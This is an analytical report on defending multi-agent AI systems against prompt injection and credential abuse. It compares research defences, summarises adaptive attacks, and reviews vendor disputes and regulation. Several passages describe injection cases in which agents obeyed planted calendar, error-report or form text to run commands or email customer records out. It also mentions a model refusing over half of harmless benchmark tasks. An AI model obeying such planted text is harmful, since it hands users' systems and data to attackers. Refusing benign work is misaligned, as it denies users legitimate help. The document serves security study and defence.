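The defence lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by about 21 percentage points, even though the benchmark's attacks never worked on that model. It may still be useful, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and a determined attacker would try others. Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. With those refusals excluded, the defence lowered its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

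Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the performance loss to shrink as models improve, because better models write better plans, but the trend is uneven. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL, while Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.9%. Many failures happened because the agent discovered only halfway through that it needed a step its plan didn't contain.

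Multi-CaMeL protects handoffs between agents, but both sides have to use it. The fictional company can't check how the billing vendor's agent separates instructions from data. The current interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies, so untrusted data might still end up in an instruction.

### Checking just before the call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent work normally, without a fixed plan, and intervenes just before each tool call. The system traces which sources could have influenced the call and compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request.

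Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent, a much smaller drop than with CaMeL or FIDES. However, the version that Li and colleagues tested can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked. Their full proof covers a stricter version that they didn't test, so the results don't show how many tasks an agent would complete with the strongest guarantee.

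A defence faces a harder test when attackers know how it works. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Those defences relied on a model or a filter to resist planted text. The newer systems enforce rules outside the model, which should make them more robust, but few researchers have tried to break them.

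Progent applies privilege rules to each tool call. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Li and colleagues ran their own adaptive search against PACE, and all 30 attempts failed, but with so few attempts, a true success rate of almost 10% is still plausible.

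### Attested agents in the cloud

The defences so far assume that the agent's own software is intact. Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system for companies that don't want to trust the cloud operator with that software. Omega runs agents in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, and runs the model on a graphics processor with similar protection.

Before sending any data, a user can request an attestation, a hardware-signed report containing cryptographic fingerprints of the software. After a task, Omega adds fingerprints of the agent, model, policy, input and result, so the user can check that the expected software produced the answer. Omega reuses the fingerprints of parts that haven't changed, because fingerprinting a model alone took 15.6 seconds.

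Omega also controls what agents do. They have no direct network access, so a separate component checks every message to an MCP server or another agent against rules such as a list of permitted recipients or a maximum number of purchases. With the model GPT-OSS 120B, five kinds of attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials without these rules and in none with them. Planted text still disrupted ordinary work when the rules were on. The model completed 81% of tasks, compared with 99% without an attack.

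Bodea and colleagues designed the attacks and wrote a policy for each one. They ran the tests without the hardware layer that is supposed to isolate agents from the rest of Omega, and one of the five results assumes that the user refuses the harmful action.

Omega mainly guards the boundary between the assistant and the cloud, where identity standards offer little help. It doesn't protect against a component that an attacker takes over after validation. Attestation also doesn't establish whether the expected software is safe. A fully attested assistant can still follow instructions in a planted email if its rules permit the action.

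### Gateways and outgoing traffic

A gateway is a practical place to enforce such rules, because calls to many models and tools already pass through it. Dantuluri and Sundi describe VotalAI's product, in which one gateway authenticates agents, decides which tools they may use, limits their request rates and inspects content. A full content check takes about 190 milliseconds, far longer than an authorization decision. These are the vendor's descriptions, and the paper doesn't test the product's security.

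A gateway sits between the company's agents and the services they use, so security staff can block a tool for every agent at once. But the gateway may also hold the credentials for all those services, so one break-in can expose them together. The LiteLLM flaw let strangers reach tools through the gateway without any valid credential. A gateway also can't control an agent that has its own key and contacts a service directly.

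Controlling outgoing traffic closes that last route if the network lets agents connect only through the gateway or a similar proxy. But a list of approved addresses fails when an attacker has an account at one of them, as the uploads from Claude Cowork showed. The control also applies only to the company's own network, so it doesn't cover the billing agent.

### Human approval

Human approval is the last check before an action takes effect. It is often the only defence that can handle a real customer's emailed change of address, because a reviewer can phone the customer to confirm it. But reviewers can't phone about every request, and approval becomes less reliable as the number of prompts grows.

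In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how far data labels can reduce the number of prompts. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and can take the security policies into account when it plans. They used OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks.

| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
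|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels, asking only when a policy check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

If a support team's work resembled the benchmark, 200 requests a day would produce about 100 prompts with the ordinary agent and about 35 with PRUDENTIA. No people took part in the study, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users approve the right actions and stop the malicious ones, so the reduction doesn't show that people would make better decisions.

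PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approval prompts by asking the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking. This is risky if the user overlooks an eleventh job that an attacker has hidden in the text, because the label no longer distinguishes that job from the others after the endorsement.

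Approval also fails if the screen describes the action wrongly or incompletely. The prompt "update contact details for this customer" is accurate but omits the new address, the one thing Maria needs to check. If the hijacked model writes the description, it can omit even more. The surrounding program should therefore display the exact values in the call. Kolluri and colleagues suggest also labeling each value with its source, since an attacker can't change the labels. Maria could then notice that the new address came from a stranger's email.

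### Which defence helps against what

| Defence | Token theft | Injected action | Exfiltration | Compromised remote agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker with narrow, holder-bound tokens | Makes a copied token useless without the holder's identity | Stops actions outside the task | Stops access to data outside the task | Limits its access to the task, but doesn't check its answers |
| CaMeL and FIDES | No effect | Stop actions that untrusted text introduces, if the labels are right | Stop direct transfers to people who may not read the data | Can treat its answers as untrusted, but can't control data it already has |
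| Omega | Protects tokens in memory from the cloud operator | Stops actions that its rules forbid | Blocks recipients that aren't on its list | Detects altered software at validation, but not a later takeover |
| Gateway | Can keep credentials out of agents, but a break-in may expose many | Stops calls that its rules forbid | Can block or log transfers that pass through it | Can cut off further requests |
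| Control of outgoing traffic | Can stop a token from leaving, but not its use afterwards | No effect on actions at approved services | Blocks unapproved destinations, but not an attacker's account at an approved one | No effect after the handoff |
| Human approval | No effect | Works if the person sees the exact action and has time to check it | Works if the prompt shows the data and the recipient | Can prevent the handoff, but not what happens after it |

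## Who has to find and fix a fault that lies between two vendors?

At a boundary between vendors, each company can argue that another should put these defences in place. The procedure for a bug in one product is well established. A researcher reports it, the vendor confirms it and releases a fix, and the flaw usually gets an entry in a public catalogue. But suppose a planted email makes the support assistant change a customer's invoice address. The mail vendor delivered a message that Maria was entitled to read. The model's vendor never promised that the model would ignore every planted instruction. The billing vendor accepted a valid credential and made a change that the credential permitted.

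The fictional company combined these products, so only it could list all the connections, but it can't change the vendors' code. Each vendor can change its own code but knows only its own side of a boundary.

### A calendar event that ran code

In February 2026, the browser security firm LayerX described such a dispute in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The extensions are MCP servers that Anthropic distributes through its marketplace. They run on the user's computer without a sandbox, so they can read files and run system commands.

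The test combined two connectors, one that read Google Calendar and one that could run commands. A calendar event contained plainly worded instructions to download code and run it. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them, and Claude ran the code. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a program that can run commands unless the user has knowingly agreed at least once.

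Anthropic declined to change anything, telling LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic argued that users choose which servers to install, and that the attack works only if they have also allowed the tools to run without prompts. It advised users to be as cautious with these servers as with any other third-party software.

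The two accounts are compatible. LayerX reports that no confirmation prompt appeared, and Anthropic says the user must have given permission earlier. But that permission covered each tool separately. Nobody asked the user whether text from the calendar could start a command, which is the same gap that let seven approvals create 12 paths. A user who lets a command tool run without confirmation is probably thinking of their own requests, not of instructions in a stranger's invitation.

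LayerX assigned the severity score of 10 out of 10 itself. It also doesn't estimate how many of the 10,000 users had both kinds of tool and had turned off the prompts, so the number at risk could be much smaller.

### Where vendors draw the line

Cloud companies have long published shared-responsibility models, which list the provider's security tasks and the customer's. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, wants an equivalent for AI tools, which TechSpective (2026) says nobody has written yet. Vendors' answers to researchers give some idea of how they divide the work in practice.

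| Vendor and case | What the vendor did | What it left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, desktop extensions | Made no change | Users decide what to install and what may run without prompts |
| Sentry, fake error reports | Blocked the text used in the test | Agent makers must stop models from obeying such reports |
| Microsoft, Copilot Studio forms | Fixed the flaw on its own servers | Nothing |
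| Salesforce, Agentforce forms | Called the route by which data left "configuration-specific" | Customers can turn on human approval |

Sentry collects error reports from applications. The key for submitting reports is visible in a website's code by design, so anyone can submit a report. In June 2026, the firm Tenet Security sent fake reports containing a false solution, and programming agents that read them through MCP ran Tenet's command on developers' machines. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives a success rate of 85% in controlled tests, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test package.

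Sentry acknowledged the problem but called a fix at the root "technically not defensible". According to Pinggy (2026), its reason was that it can't distinguish planted text from genuine notes about an error. The objection is fair, because error reports have to carry whatever text an application sends. Labelling the text as untrusted might not help much either, because the agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data.

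The Microsoft and Salesforce cases are the closest comparison because Capsule Security reported nearly the same attack on both. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how an outsider typed instructions into a form and the agent emailed customer records to an outside address. Microsoft issued a CVE and rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but pointed to its optional approval step. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described".

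Each company supplied the form, the agent and the records in its own case, so it could fix the whole path alone. In the Anthropic and Sentry cases, other companies supplied part of the path. That may explain why neither vendor accepted responsibility for fixing the problem, although four publicised cases are too few to establish a pattern.

A vendor can also act without accepting blame. Salesforce disabled the Drift connection on August 27, 2025, and all other Salesloft integrations the next day, but stated that the incident did not come from a flaw in its core platform (Salesforce, *Security Advisories*). Customers still depended on other companies to tell them about the theft. Cloudflare heard about the breach only on August 23, three days after Drift's tokens were revoked (Kolhe, 2026, *AI Security*). Revoking those tokens did not cancel the 104 Cloudflare API tokens that the attacker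 had taken.

### Reconstructing one action

If the customer complained several weeks later that a stranger had been receiving its invoices, an investigator at the fictional company would have to work backwards from the changed address.

| Question | Record | Who holds it | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the address change, and under which account? | Change log | Billing vendor, or the ledger's operator if the address is stored there | A shared service account hides which agent made the change |
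| Which task led to the change? | The billing agent's task history and tool calls | Billing vendor | The company can't observe these steps and may have no right to the records |
| Who sent the task? | The message and the credential that came with it | Billing vendor and the company | Maria's name in the message is unverified |
| Why did the assistant send it? | The full text that the model received, and its reply | The company's gateway, and perhaps the model vendor | Either may have logged the call but not the text |
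| Where did the instruction come from? | The emails that the search returned | Mail vendor | Someone may have deleted the email, and an access log alone doesn't reveal which message influenced the model |
| What did Maria ask for? | Her question | The company | The log may have expired |

The link between the email and the assistant's decision is the hardest to establish. If the company saved everything the model read, the investigator could run the model several times with the email and several times without it. If the request to change the address appears only when the email is there, the email probably caused it. This test works only while the vendor still offers the same version of the model. Saving everything the model reads also creates another copy of customers' mail and records that an attacker could steal.

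O'Reilly recommends logging which agent started a task, which permissions it passed on, which agents it called and what each one accessed. In this case, the log would record that the assistant read the email and later contacted the billing agent, but not that one led to the other.

In a February survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, also cites Arkose's later data on AI agents that visit businesses' websites. Of the agent sessions Arkose judged legitimate, 97.7% carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented, so the businesses had no verified identity to log.

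### What a trace identifier can prove

A shared trace identifier would speed up the search, because the investigator could look up one identifier in each company's log instead of comparing timestamps. Matching identifiers are good evidence that the entries belong to the same task, as long as no service falsified them.

The label is not evidence that anyone authorized a request, though, because nobody signs it and any service that receives it can attach it to an unrelated request. Even an accurate trace wouldn't show that Maria never asked for the change of address. It would only connect the change to her question, because the assistant sent the change while working on that question.

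A missing label is ambiguous too, because the service may have dropped it or may have had no part in the task. If an attacker planted a false memory in an earlier session, as MemGhost does, the action it later causes would normally have a new label, so the trace would begin after the attack.

Signed delegation records would prove more. The O'Reilly article proposes short-lived tokens that carry an agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and the origin of its authority, so that the tokens can serve as audit evidence. An investigator could then verify that the assistant had delegated the change under Maria's authority, but would still have to examine what the model had read to determine whether she wanted the change.

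### What public bodies ask for

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for a project on the subject at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify and authorise agents, limit prompt injection, and audit agents' actions so that nobody can later deny them. It accepted comments until April 2.

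The project would test commercially available products and produce a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) announced a November 10 talk on the next steps. NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, as National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports, and separately asked for information on agent security.

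The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. Three entries concern boundaries directly. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises them:

- **ASI02, tool misuse:** an agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input.
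- **ASI03, identity and privilege abuse:** an agent reuses, escalates or leaks credentials or access that it inherited.
- **ASI07, insecure communication between agents:** messages lack authentication or protection, so an attacker can, for example, forge them.

The invoice attack would fit the first entry. OWASP (2025) lists EchoLeak under a different entry, agent goal hijack (ASI01), so the categories overlap. In this summary, ASI07 doesn't obviously cover Unit 42's research assistant, which sent harmful instructions through a properly established connection. The list gives companies common names for these risks, but it can't require a vendor to fix them.

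The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers "products with digital elements", which roughly means hardware and software sold in the EU. According to TechInformed, since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in such a product or a severe incident affecting its security. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists further deadlines of 72 hours and 14 days.

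The deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so the eight days that an intruder went unnoticed at a company like Mittwald would not count. The duty also covers products that the manufacturer sold before the Act applied or no longer supports, as Addleshaw Goddard explains.

Most of the researchers' attacks on agents would not trigger this duty, because there is no evidence that anyone used them against real victims. Even after a real attack, if every product had worked as documented, each manufacturer might conclude that the vulnerability was not in its own product. Manufacturers that are unsure can report voluntarily.

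Software that runs only on remote servers and that people use through a browser is not itself a product under the Act, according to guidance that the European Commission published on July 27 (Heuking, 2026). The Act covers such a service only if it supports a product as "remote data processing". *The new CRA guidance in practice* (SCHUTZWERK, 2026) gives three conditions for this. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must lose one of its functions without it, and the product's manufacturer must have developed the software or be responsible for its development, regardless of who operates it.

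These conditions could split one agent's task into covered and uncovered parts. A desktop assistant sold in the EU is probably a product, and the hosted service its maker built for it probably counts as remote data processing. An MCP server developed and hosted by an unrelated company would probably not count as part of the assistant. The billing agent would probably also be outside the Act, since its vendor offers it only as a hosted service. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, may still require a report if personal data leaks.

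| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Draft; comments closed on April 2 | None binding; the planned result is a practical guide |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published in December 2025 | Voluntary guidance |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | In force since September 11, 2026 | Binding on manufacturers of covered products |
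| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Apply from December 11, 2027 | Binding from that date |
| The Commission's guidance on the Act | Published on July 27, 2026 | Not binding, but authorities are expected to consult it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) |

### Safer defaults or customers' choices

The case for leaving combinations to customers is that only they know which ones they need. A developer may want an agent to both read error reports and run commands so that it can fix bugs. Blocking every such combination would make agents much less useful, and asking for approval at each step would teach people to approve without reading. Capsule similarly objects that Salesforce's approval step defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

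Capsule concludes from this that platforms should ship with safer defaults, so that text from outsiders can't change an agent's goals. No vendor can guarantee that with current models, but vendors can restrict what an agent does after reading such text, and they do change their defaults. In August 2025, for example, Salesforce announced changes to the confirmation setting for agent actions such as adding a comment to a case or cancelling an order, to reduce the risk from prompt injection.

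Customers may not govern these combinations well by themselves. The ServiceNow agents could recruit one another because of default settings that an administrator might never have examined, and a connector can gain new tools after a customer has approved it. The official TypeScript SDK's audience check protects a server only if its developer turns it on. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require covered products to have a secure default configuration, but it is not yet clear how authorities will apply that to a combination of products.

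The maker of the application that brings the data and the tools together is the strongest candidate for setting the default. Google Calendar had no information about the command tool, and Sentry can't tell what an agent will do with an error report. Claude Desktop handled both the calendar text and the request to run a command, so Anthropic could have made it require confirmation for that combination even when the user had approved each tool separately. A developer who needs the combination could then allow it for a particular project. This would add some prompts, but only where outside text comes before a dangerous action.

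That default would not help the fictional company. It is the vendors' customer, but it also built its own assistant, so its developers would have to write the rule themselves.
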